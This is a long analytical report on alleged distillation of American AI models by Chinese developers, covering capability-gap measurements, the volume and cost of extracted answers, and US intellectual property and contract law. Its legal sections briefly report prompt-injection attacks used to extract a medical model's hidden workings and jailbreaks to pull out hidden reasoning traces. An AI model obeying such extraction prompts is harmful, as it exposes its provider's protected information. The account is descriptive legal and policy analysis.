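The official's explanation depends on the gap having narrowed, but measurements conflict on whether it has. Testers usually express the gap as the number of months between an American model reaching a given level and a Chinese model reaching it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), compared 35 models on 16 tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its method comes from school examinations. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and estimates both from the results by assuming that the chance of success is

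$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by $10^{460/400}$, or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

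In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 had matched American models only two months older. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some whose questions are not public. On one of these, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent.

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025. It also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is a different comparison because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open, but the best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 465* (2026), quotes figures for cybersecurity alone from Britain's AI Security Institute. The table adds a later result from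 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and an Epoch estimate for the newer GLM-5.3, reported by Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Z.ai is another name for Zhipu.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
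| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | Clark |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Clark |
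| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Ahmed |

Only the cybersecurity figures show a clear narrowing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's May results showed the gap widening, while an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded the gap had "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. But on an easy test, a small difference in scores can mean a lag of many months. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by six points on the science test GPQA Diamond, where both scored at least 90 per cent, but by 34 points on PortBench.

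Release dates also distort the comparison. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, the gap between public models understates the gap between the companies' best internal models, and quicker release explains some of the speed that American officials attribute to distillation.

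Distillation could have had a large effect even though the gap has mostly stayed within four to eight months. American models improved quickly over the same period, so the Chinese developers may have needed distillation just to keep the gap from widening. But the official's claim would then be that distillation helped them keep pace, which is harder to test than a claim that it caused a sudden gain.

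### The volume of text and its price

Anthropic counted exchanges, so any estimate of the amount of text depends on an assumed length. At 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges in its February report contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its base model V3. The February and September reports together cover roughly 200 million exchanges, which at the same length contain 400 billion tokens, or 2.7 per cent of V3's training text.

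The assumed length may be too short. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange because much of the traffic involved programming agents, which read and write a lot of text. The table prices the totals at $25 per million tokens, the output rate that Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) gives for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in the month it made its first accusations. For a newer teacher, the cost would change in proportion to its price.

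| Exchanges | Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Share of V3's training text | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 2,000 | 32 billion | 0.2% | $0.8 million |
| 16 million | 10,000 to 25,000 | 160 to 400 billion | 1.1 to 2.7% | $4 to 10 million |
| 200 million | 2,000 | 400 billion | 2.7% | $10 million |
| 200 million | 10,000 to 25,000 | 2 to 5 trillion | 14 to 34% | $50 to 125 million |

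The figure in the last row is probably much too high. An agent sends back its earlier text with each new request, so most of the tokens in a long exchange are input, which costs $5 per million. If nine-tenths are input, the average price is $7 per million and the maximum falls from $125 million to $35 million. The repeated text also adds nothing to a training set, so less of the total is useful. The companies may have paid less than list price, since some of the traffic came through resellers and subscriptions. No single student model learned from all of this text, because the totals combine traffic from several competing companies.

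Even so, the answers were cheap. A 2,000-token answer costs five cents at the output rate, and the February total costs about a seventh of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run.

### Why a small share can still matter

V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens are a poor benchmark for the value of distilled answers, because developers use those answers mainly in post-training, where datasets are far smaller. Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, says its set of example answers contained 20 billion tokens and that a set ten times larger would have been reasonable. Even the lowest estimate of the February traffic, 32 billion tokens, exceeds the Olmo 3 set. If the developers had kept only one exchange in sixty, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, 16 million exchanges would still have left about 270,000 examples. By comparison, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil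 R1 into its smaller models.

Post-training has also become a much larger part of development. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power rose from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent in late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67 to 7 per cent. Chinese developers may divide their computing power differently.

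This growth makes good starting examples more important, but most of the added computing goes to the attempts that the student has to write itself during reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that another model's text cannot replace these attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, by a Zyphra developer, likewise says that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces "the real capabilities leaps".

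The benefit of a good start from distillation depends on what the student model can already do, because reinforcement learning stalls if none of the model's attempts succeed. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as the physics covered by CritPt, a test on which American laboratories are far ahead. He thinks the effect is shrinking for models that are already strong.

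A developer short of chips has a further reason to distil. Lambert describes paid access to another company's model as a way to get more computing power, since the provider's chips generate the data. American limits on chip sales make this access more valuable to Chinese companies. It would help them even if Claude were no better a teacher than a model they could run themselves.

### What Moonshot says about Kimi K3

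Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the strongest open-weight model yet. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot credits the model's design. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token, activating 16 of 896 blocks called experts. Moonshot also changed how the model passes information along a text and between its layers. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* quotes the company's estimate that these changes, together with "refined training and data recipes", made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2.

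Moonshot's experiments support part of the 2.5-fold improvement. With the new connections between layers, a model needed 20 per cent less computing power to match a standard one, a 1.25-fold gain. If the gains multiply, the other changes must account for another factor of two. Some of that may come from the "data recipes", which could include text from other companies' models, so the 2.5 figure does not show how much of the improvement came from better architecture and how much from better data.

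Lambert concludes that distillation contributed to Moonshot's K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He also argues that Claude Fable 5, which Kratsios says Moonshot distilled, came out too late for Moonshot to have used it to train K3. Lambert favours open models and admires Moonshot's team, but his argument about dates does not depend on either. That argument does not cover the older Claude models that Moonshot allegedly used.

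Zvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index lies exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and doubts that K3 performs much better in practice than one would expect from its size. K3 therefore needs no special explanation, but distillation might help explain the trend itself, because the developers of the earlier Chinese models may have distilled too.

### Clues from the accused companies

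If distillation were the main source of progress, the companies that did the most of it should tend to have the best models, but Anthropic's figures don't fit that pattern. Sokhansanj points out that in February Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to Moonshot or MiniMax, although DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. Two months later, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested. In September, Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to Alibaba than to Moonshot or Zhipu, but in July Lambert had ranked Moonshot third in the world, Zhipu fifth and Alibaba eighth.

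This is weak evidence against a simple link between volume and strength. Anthropic's counts cover different periods and only one provider, and data from May to July would mostly have gone into later models. Companies that are behind also have the most reason to copy, which could hide a real benefit of copying.

Evidence on the other side comes from skills that American companies withhold. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American assessment of K3's ability to attack computer systems. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. The Decoder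 therefore suggests that K3 learned general skills from Claude's answers but could not learn the attacks that Claude's filters block.

The explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may have trained K3 less on such tasks. The explanation also fits Zhipu poorly, which Anthropic accuses of distillation too. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in cybersecurity, where American filters block the most answers, than it was overall.

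Zhipu says it built GLM-5.3 by extending GLM-5.2's post-training with "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute". Environments are simulated settings where a model practises and earns rewards. Lambert argues that a developer cannot distil environments or the systems that run them at scale. A rival's model could still help write the tasks or grade the attempts. Lambert also mentions reports that American data companies sell such environments to Chinese developers. If so, Chinese developers are buying some American expertise, and blocking distillation would not stop that.

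The closest thing to a natural experiment came in November 2026, when Reuters' sources said that better safeguards had helped to delay Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5. If they are right, Zhipu had been relying on outputs that it could not quickly replace. But a delay is better evidence of how much a developer's schedule depended on distillation than of how good its models would eventually have been without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would cause only a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies, which have other sources of data. Reuters also reported that new limits on computing power could cause further delays, which will be harder to attribute to safeguards alone.

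Judging by the public evidence, distillation probably saved some developers time, especially on new skills. That evidence doesn't support calling it the main cause of their progress, but it doesn't rule that out either.

### A study that could settle it

A researcher could measure the effect by taking one large base model, comparable to those of the accused companies, and repeating its post-training with different starting examples. Four versions would answer most of the question:

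- one with answers from a closed frontier model, such as Claude;
- one with answers from the best open-weight models whose licences allow it;
- one with examples that the model's own developer generated and checked;
- one with examples bought from human experts, at the same total cost as Claude's answers.

Each version would then undergo the same reinforcement learning with the same amount of computing power. This step is essential because an early advantage might shrink to nothing or grow during that training. The researcher would test the finished models on private tasks and use a trend line like CAISI's to convert score differences into months. Repeating the first version with 150,000, 3 million and 16 million exchanges would show where additional answers stop helping.

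The second version matters most for policy because, if it came within a few weeks of the first, blocking access to Claude would barely slow a rival, however much the rival had copied. Sokhansanj has proposed that CAISI study whether open-weight models already provide the same benefit, and which kinds of access matter most. CAISI has the tests for this, but it would need far more computing power than an evaluation requires, and a provider's permission to train on closed outputs.

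Such a study would show what distillation can add to a model, but not what it added to Qwen or Kimi. That depends on how many of the answers their developers kept and at which stage they used them, and only the companies' training records would show this. Anthropic could contribute sooner by publishing the full results of its own research.

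## Copyright, patents and trade secrets in model outputs

Accusers often describe distillation as theft of intellectual property, which is accurate only if some law gives a provider property in what its model writes or can do. A study that measured exactly what Qwen or Kimi gained from Claude's answers would not show that Anthropic owned what their developers took. In the United States, the laws that might give a provider such property are copyright, which protects original expression; patent law, which protects inventions; and trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret.

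### Who wrote the answer

A provider can own copyright in its model's answers only if the answers have an author. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture made by his program, the Creativity Machine, and named the program as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025) reasoned that other rules in the Copyright Act make little sense if a machine can be an author. A copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's spouse or children, and an owner must sign any transfer. An employer can hold the copyright in an employee's work, but only because the law treats the employer as the author of something a person created.

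On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That ended the case, but the justices can still take up the question of AI authorship later.

The appeals court did not decide whether Thaler was himself the author because he built and used the machine, since he raised that argument too late. An AI company could make the same argument about its chatbot's output, but it would probably lose under the test that the U.S. Copyright Office set out in January 2025. According to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright covers AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, and writing prompts is not enough. If a customer who asks for a particular poem has not done enough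 to be its author, an engineer who never saw the request has done even less. The Office's view does not bind judges, but Hulse, Newby and colleagues, in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, wrote in early 2025 that most courts had so far agreed with it.

Some model outputs contain copyrighted text. If a model polishes a customer's short story, the customer still owns the story, and if it repeats a page of a novel, the novelist owns the page. A distiller who trained on that text might infringe the customer's or novelist's copyright, but the model provider would gain no claim of its own.

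Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-authorship rule will have little practical effect, because people can still protect what they make with the help of AI. The rule matters more for distillation, where software sends prompts in bulk and nobody shapes the individual answers. The Copyright Office considered whether AI output needs new legal protection and found that nobody had made the case for it. Hulse and colleagues note that the Office rejected an argument from international competition, similar to the one providers now make about Chinese distillers.

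### Ideas, methods and behaviour

The student model raises a separate question, because it mostly reproduces the teacher's behaviour rather than its sentences. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself or a method of doing something. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* cites *Lotus v. Borland*, where a court treated a spreadsheet program's menu structure as an unprotected method of operation. A model's way of working through a problem looks more like that menu than like a novel. The cost of training the model doesn't help the provider, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* that hard work alone does not earn a copyright.

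Monash Lens also compares distillation to reverse engineering, which means studying a finished product to learn how it works. In *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, courts allowed companies to reverse engineer software because they sought its functional elements. Distillers are in a stronger position in one respect, since their training sets consist mostly of text that nobody owns. The companies in those cases had to copy protected code in the process and needed the courts to excuse it.

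A provider could argue instead that the student is an unauthorised copy of the teacher. Hulse and colleagues doubt this would succeed, because the two models may have different architectures and because a model is mainly a large set of numbers, with little that a court would recognise as expression. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, also concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law, though she thinks lawmakers will soon have to reconsider the rules.

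### What the fair-use rulings mean for distillers

Fair use is the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. A distiller needs this defence only if somebody holds copyright in the text, which is not the case for most model answers. Fair use rulings matter for answers that contain a person's writing, and would matter for all answers if Congress extended copyright to AI output.

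The case most like distillation is *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, which the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit decided on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that Thomson Reuters refused to license its content, so ROSS bought training material from another company. That company had written question-and-answer pairs from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors add to court judgments. A distiller who collects a rival's answers through resellers and trains a competing model on them does something very similar.

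ROSS lost because the court found its use "minimally transformative, at best", according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, since its tool did the same job as Westlaw. ROSS argued that it had copied the headnotes only as an intermediate step. The court replied that such copying is justified only when there is no other way to reach unprotected material, and ROSS could have used the judgments themselves, which are free. The court also counted the harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data. A distiller would have trouble with each of these points, because its student competes with the teacher, it could have paid people to write the examples, and OpenAI already sells customers the means to distil its models on its own terms.

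But people wrote the headnotes. If Claude had written identical summaries, copyright would probably not have protected them, and ROSS would not have needed a defence. The court also distinguished ROSS's tool, which only retrieved existing passages, from generative models, which write new text.

Two California judges had already ruled on generative models. The table lists the main cases, based on The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Details of the two undecided suits come from Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*.

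| Case | Training text | Ruling | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | Westlaw headnotes | Not fair use | Back in the trial court for remaining issues and damages |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Books | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not (June 2025) | Court approved a $1.5 billion settlement over the pirated copies in July 2026 |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Books | Fair use on the evidence presented (June 2025) | Ruling covers only the thirteen authors who sued |
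| New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI | 10.8 million works | None yet | OpenAI asked for a fair-use ruling in September 2026 |
| Music publishers against Anthropic | Song lyrics | None yet | Judge heard arguments on 21 October 2026 |

The judge in *Kadrey* warned that such training will often be illegal, because AI-written books could flood the market for the originals. The courts also disagree about whether lost licence fees count as harm. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) notes that the Third Circuit counted them and the California judges did not, but suggests that the rulings may be compatible if licence fees matter only when the training is not transformative.

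The pending cases will not give a provider rights against a distiller, whatever the outcome. If OpenAI and Anthropic win, distillers can cite the same rulings in their own defence. If they lose, newspapers and songwriters will gain rights against AI companies, but the companies will gain none in their models' answers. In *Bartz*, the judge treated the training separately from the way Anthropic had obtained and kept its copies. That distinction could count against distillers, because a developer who may lawfully train on an answer may still be liable for how it got the answer.

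### Patents

Patents protect how something works, so they might seem better suited to AI than copyright. Hulse and colleagues, writing for the law firm Fenwick, suggested that patents could be a "silver bullet". A provider could patent a process of running a new kind of teacher model, collecting its outputs and training a student model on them. A distiller who followed those steps would infringe the patent, regardless of who owned the outputs.

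Researchers have known about distillation for years, so a patent used against it would have to rest on something new in the teacher model. The provider would have to describe that feature publicly, as Monash Lens points out, and give up the secrecy that now protects it. It would also have to prove that the student had learned from that teacher. Hulse and colleagues hope that watermarks will eventually provide the proof, but a badly chosen key can flag models that did not learn from the teacher. They also cite a study of patent suits between competitors in which courts that had found infringement permanently banned it in about four cases out of five. Sokhansanj observes that frontier laboratories have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

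### Are a model's answers secret?

Trade secret law is more promising for providers because it requires neither a human author nor a public description. The federal statute protects information that has "independent economic value" because it is not "generally known" or "readily ascertainable", as long as the owner takes "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A model's weights and training methods easily qualify, as the trade secret lawyer Tishler (2026) explains in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, but a distiller sees only the model's answers.

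The owner must also show that someone took the secret by improper means or misused it in some other forbidden way. The statute lists misrepresentation as improper means but excludes reverse engineering. A company may therefore buy a rival's machine, take it apart and build its own, and a distiller can claim to have done the same with a model. Using fraudulent accounts weakens that defence but does not make the model's answers secret, and the provider has to prove both secrecy and wrongdoing.

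Secrecy is the harder of these to prove. Sokhansanj points out that anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs, and *Trinidad v. OpenAI* supports him by analogy. Mondaq's article on the case reports that a woman accused OpenAI of taking ideas she had developed in ChatGPT. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed her claim because she had shared the ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. OpenAI's terms made her the owner of her outputs, but the judge held that owning information does not make it secret. A provider is in a similar position when it sends answers to customers who are free to publish them. Its terms may forbid customers to train a competing model, but that restricts how they use the answers and doesn't require them to keep the answers confidential. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the woman had no lawyer.

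### Taking too much of something public

The best argument for providers is that a collection can be secret even if anyone may see its parts. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court allowed the claim to proceed because the defendants could have misappropriated the collection as a whole, even though no single quote was secret. Visitors had implicit permission to collect as many quotes as a person could, the judges wrote, but using a bot to gather far more "may well be" improper. They compared this to taking aerial photographs of something hidden from the ground. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to unauthorised distillation.

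The comparison is most convincing if the secret is the model's behaviour as a whole. A distiller samples the teacher's mapping from inputs to outputs much as the bot sampled the insurance database. Tishler quotes an analysis that instead treats the "learned representations" inside the model as the secret. That view fits distillation less well, because the distiller never sees the teacher's representations and the student forms its own.

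Sokhansanj considers *Compulife* the outer limit of trade secret protection. The case involved a proprietary database and an allegation of copied software code, and distillation involves neither. The judges also assumed that Compulife had agreed only to what a person could collect by hand. AI companies, by contrast, design their APIs for software and charge by the token, so they sell automated requests in large numbers. If mass collection through an API is improper, it must be because of the false identities and the evasion of bans rather than the volume. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking a provider's terms is enough to turn reverse engineering into misappropriation.

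### Prompts that draw out hidden information

A company has a better claim to secrecy over information it doesn't show customers. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI model that answers medical questions, sued three competitors in 2025 for allegedly extracting such information. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway Medical of posing as a medical provider and sending dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, inputs designed to make the model reveal how it worked. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not identified any trade secret.

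Neither that suit nor a similar one against Veracity Health produced a ruling on the question. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025 after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. It planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). About a week later it settled with Veracity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). Sokhansanj mentions an unnamed jailbreaking suit, probably the one against Veracity, that settled before the court considered its merits, and says that observers found its trade secret claim highly questionable.

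### Hidden reasoning traces

A hidden reasoning trace is more like the information in the OpenEvidence suits than like an ordinary answer. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full reasoning traces or token probabilities, but he wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence they could. Later disclosures weaken that premise. Anthropic's October statement about its new safeguards implies that distillers had been extracting some reasoning, and OpenAI's November test showed that extraction was possible, though not that a rival had done it.

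A provider could make a reasonable case that such traces are trade secrets, because it withholds them from every customer and pays for defences to protect them. A defendant might reply that defences that failed about half the time, as OpenAI's original ones did in its test, were not reasonable measures. But the law does not require perfect defences, and OpenAI has since greatly strengthened its own. The defendant could also dispute the traces' value, since students trained on summaries sometimes did better than those trained on the traces in OpenAI's experiment. If the defendant used a jailbreak to get around a known restriction, that would help the provider's case, because it looks less like the ordinary study of a product.

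Distillers can also get text similar to the original without recovering it. Huang and colleagues had o1-mini expand its summaries and used the text it wrote in its visible replies. A provider would have to persuade a court that such a reconstruction discloses the secret it resembles.

A trade secret claim would therefore be most promising for exact hidden traces that a distiller extracted through false accounts, and least promising for ordinary answers that a customer bought under its own name.

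### Proving a claim, and who else might be liable

A company accused of distillation may say that it used a rival's answers only to check its own model. Musk said something similar about xAI in court, calling it "standard practice" to use other AIs for validation. Tishler notes that validation and distillation look alike from outside because both involve many structured queries and stored answers. The provider would need the defendant's internal records to show that the answers were used in training.

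Other developers might also be liable if they build on a distilled model. A company that uses someone else's trade secret can be liable if it "knew or had reason to know" that another party obtained it improperly. Tishler imagines a startup that builds on an open-weight model and later learns that its developer distilled it without permission. Trade secret law was designed for secrets that pass between identifiable people and companies, and it is unclear how it applies to weights that anyone can download. The Western laboratory that learned from Kimi could face this problem. It may have had no reason for suspicion before Anthropic accused Moonshot in February 2026. An accusation is not proof, but the laboratory would find it harder to claim ignorance afterwards.

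### Where lawyers disagree

No American court is known to have ruled on whether distillation itself violates intellectual property law. Tishler knew of no published decision directly addressing the question in May 2026, and *ROSS*, the closest case since, concerned summaries that people had written. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports lawyers' view that AI companies bring trade secret suits partly because they lack other intellectual property protection. But some of the most prominent suits concern departing staff, including xAI's suit against OpenAI, which a judge dismissed in June 2026 (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*).

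Commentators broadly agree that copyright gives providers little help, and their main dispute is over trade secrets. Sokhansanj thinks the conduct the laboratories describe is very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim. He also warns against treating distillation as trade secret theft in criminal cases or sanctions, because that definition could spread to private lawsuits before the public has debated whether AI companies should have such a right. Tishler finds a workable claim in *Compulife*, and Monash Lens considers the boundary between lawful learning and misappropriation unsettled. In *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, the law professor Lee argues that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller gained access to the teacher model and which contracts or statutes limited that access.

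## Terms of service, computer-access law and competition law

A provider can set conditions on the use of its model even if it has no copyright or trade secret in the model's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make customers agree not to use their services to build competing models. A customer who does so breaches the contract, but the provider would find it hard to win large damages or an effective court order.

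### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers contains a ban, and its terms for individuals, in force since January 2026, contain a shorter one. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, reproduces Anthropic's ban for commercial customers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover people who use Claude through its website or apps, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* apply to developers.

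| Terms | Forbidden use | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Private models that sort or classify data; customising OpenAI's own models |
| OpenAI, individuals | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | None |
| Anthropic, commercial | "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Uses "expressly approved by Anthropic" |
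| Anthropic, consumer | "develop any products or services that compete with our Services" | None |
| Google, Gemini API | "to develop models that compete with the Services" | None |

OpenAI's exceptions are narrow. A business may train a filter for abusive comments on OpenAI's answers, but only if it does not share or sell the filter. It may also use the answers to customise OpenAI's models through the company's paid services, which keeps the business as a customer.

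The exact range of models the bans cover is unclear. OpenAI's business clause applies to anything that competes with its products, so it forbids more each time OpenAI enters a new market. Anthropic's consumer clause lists training "any" AI model as an example of building a competing product. A student who used Claude to write training data for a weather model could not be sure whether the clause forbade it. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, Anthropic's usage policy of 12 November 2026 forbids training other AI models on its outputs without permission. If the summary is accurate, the ban no longer depends on whether the model competes with Anthropic's products.

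Other clauses cover the methods that distillers allegedly use. OpenAI's business customers may not trade API keys, bypass usage limits, use the service outside the countries it supports, or attempt "model extraction or stealing attacks". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbade attempts to replicate the underlying models. Google later extended the ban to "any component of the Services".

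None of the three companies relies on owning its models' outputs. In its current business agreement, which ConductAtlas dates to 1 January 2026, OpenAI transfers to the customer whatever rights it has in the outputs, "if any". Google promised in its 2024 terms not to claim ownership. Anthropic transfers its rights to consumers only if they follow its terms, so a distiller who breaks them might receive no rights. But if the outputs aren't protected by copyright, Anthropic has no copyright to withhold.

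### Licences for open-weight models

Licences for open-weight models vary more. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, by the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley, compares several. Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, forbade using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". A year later, Meta dropped that ban for Llama 3.1 and instead required developers who release a model built with Llama to start the new model's name with "Llama".

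Other developers kept restrictions. Stability AI's 2024 licence for its image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium forbids using its outputs to create or improve other general-purpose generative models. Cohere forbids users of its Aya Expanse model to generate synthetic data for commercial purposes. A developer looking for a model it may lawfully distil therefore has to check each model's licence, and sometimes each version of that licence.

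Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers can enforce such licences. An open-source licence normally gives conditional permission to copy a copyrighted work, so anyone who ignores the conditions infringes the copyright. Model weights may not be copyrightable, because an automated process sets their values and they serve a purely practical function. If they aren't, nobody needs permission to copy them. People also upload copies of open models with the terms changed or missing, so later users may never see the original licence. Meta sent copyright notices to have unofficial copies of Llama taken down, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices.

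### Who has agreed to the terms

A closed provider controls who can sign up, so it can usually show that its customers accepted the terms. American courts generally enforce terms that the customer clicked to accept, and generally do not enforce terms that are only posted on a website. Claude's users have to accept the terms to create an account. ChatGPT displays a link to its terms on its home screen, which courts treat as falling between these two cases. A distiller who opened accounts under false names has still agreed to the terms, but the provider must show which company the account holder was working for.

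Unlike copyright, a contract binds only the people who made it, so a provider's terms of service don't bind someone who later finds a model's answers. The researchers who trained student models on publicly posted ChatGPT conversations, for example, didn't need to get them from OpenAI. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California court rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that collected public Facebook and Instagram data, because the company could do so without logging in.

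A distiller could exploit this by having someone else ask the questions. Henderson and Lemley argue that the person asking would probably not breach the terms either, because AI companies generally let customers share outputs. Anthropic's commercial terms and its terms for schools close part of this gap by forbidding customers to "support any third party's attempt" to train a competing model. Anthropic could then bring a claim against the customer who collected the answers, but that customer may be a small reseller with little money, and the contract doesn't bind the company that trained on the answers.

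### What a breach would be worth

Courts normally award damages for breach of contract to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. A distiller has usually paid for the answers, so the provider's main loss is the business it later loses to the student model. To calculate that loss, the provider would have to show how many customers left because of distillation rather than the rival's good engineers or low prices. Nobody has measured that effect, even for the best-known models accused of being distilled.

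OpenAI's agreement may limit the award further. It allows OpenAI to claim lost profits when a customer breaks the ban, but caps total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a customer spent $1 million on answers in that period and used them to build a model that took $50 million in sales from OpenAI, the customer would owe at most $1 million. The cap does not apply if OpenAI proves gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Secretly training a rival looks wilful, but the customer could argue that even a deliberate breach of contract is not misconduct.

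Most disputes under the agreement go to a private arbitrator, whose decisions set no precedent. OpenAI may still ask a court to order a customer to stop unauthorised use, but that would achieve little more than closing the customer's accounts would, because the student model would already be trained. A court might also restrict the student model itself, but that would be a much bigger step.

A developer in China may have no money or offices that an American court can reach. An arbitration award may then be more useful than a court judgment, because China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, a treaty under which national courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. The provider would still have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce the award.

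Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no AI developer had tried to enforce its terms by suing for money or a court order, although people violated them constantly. The companies had only suspended accounts.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

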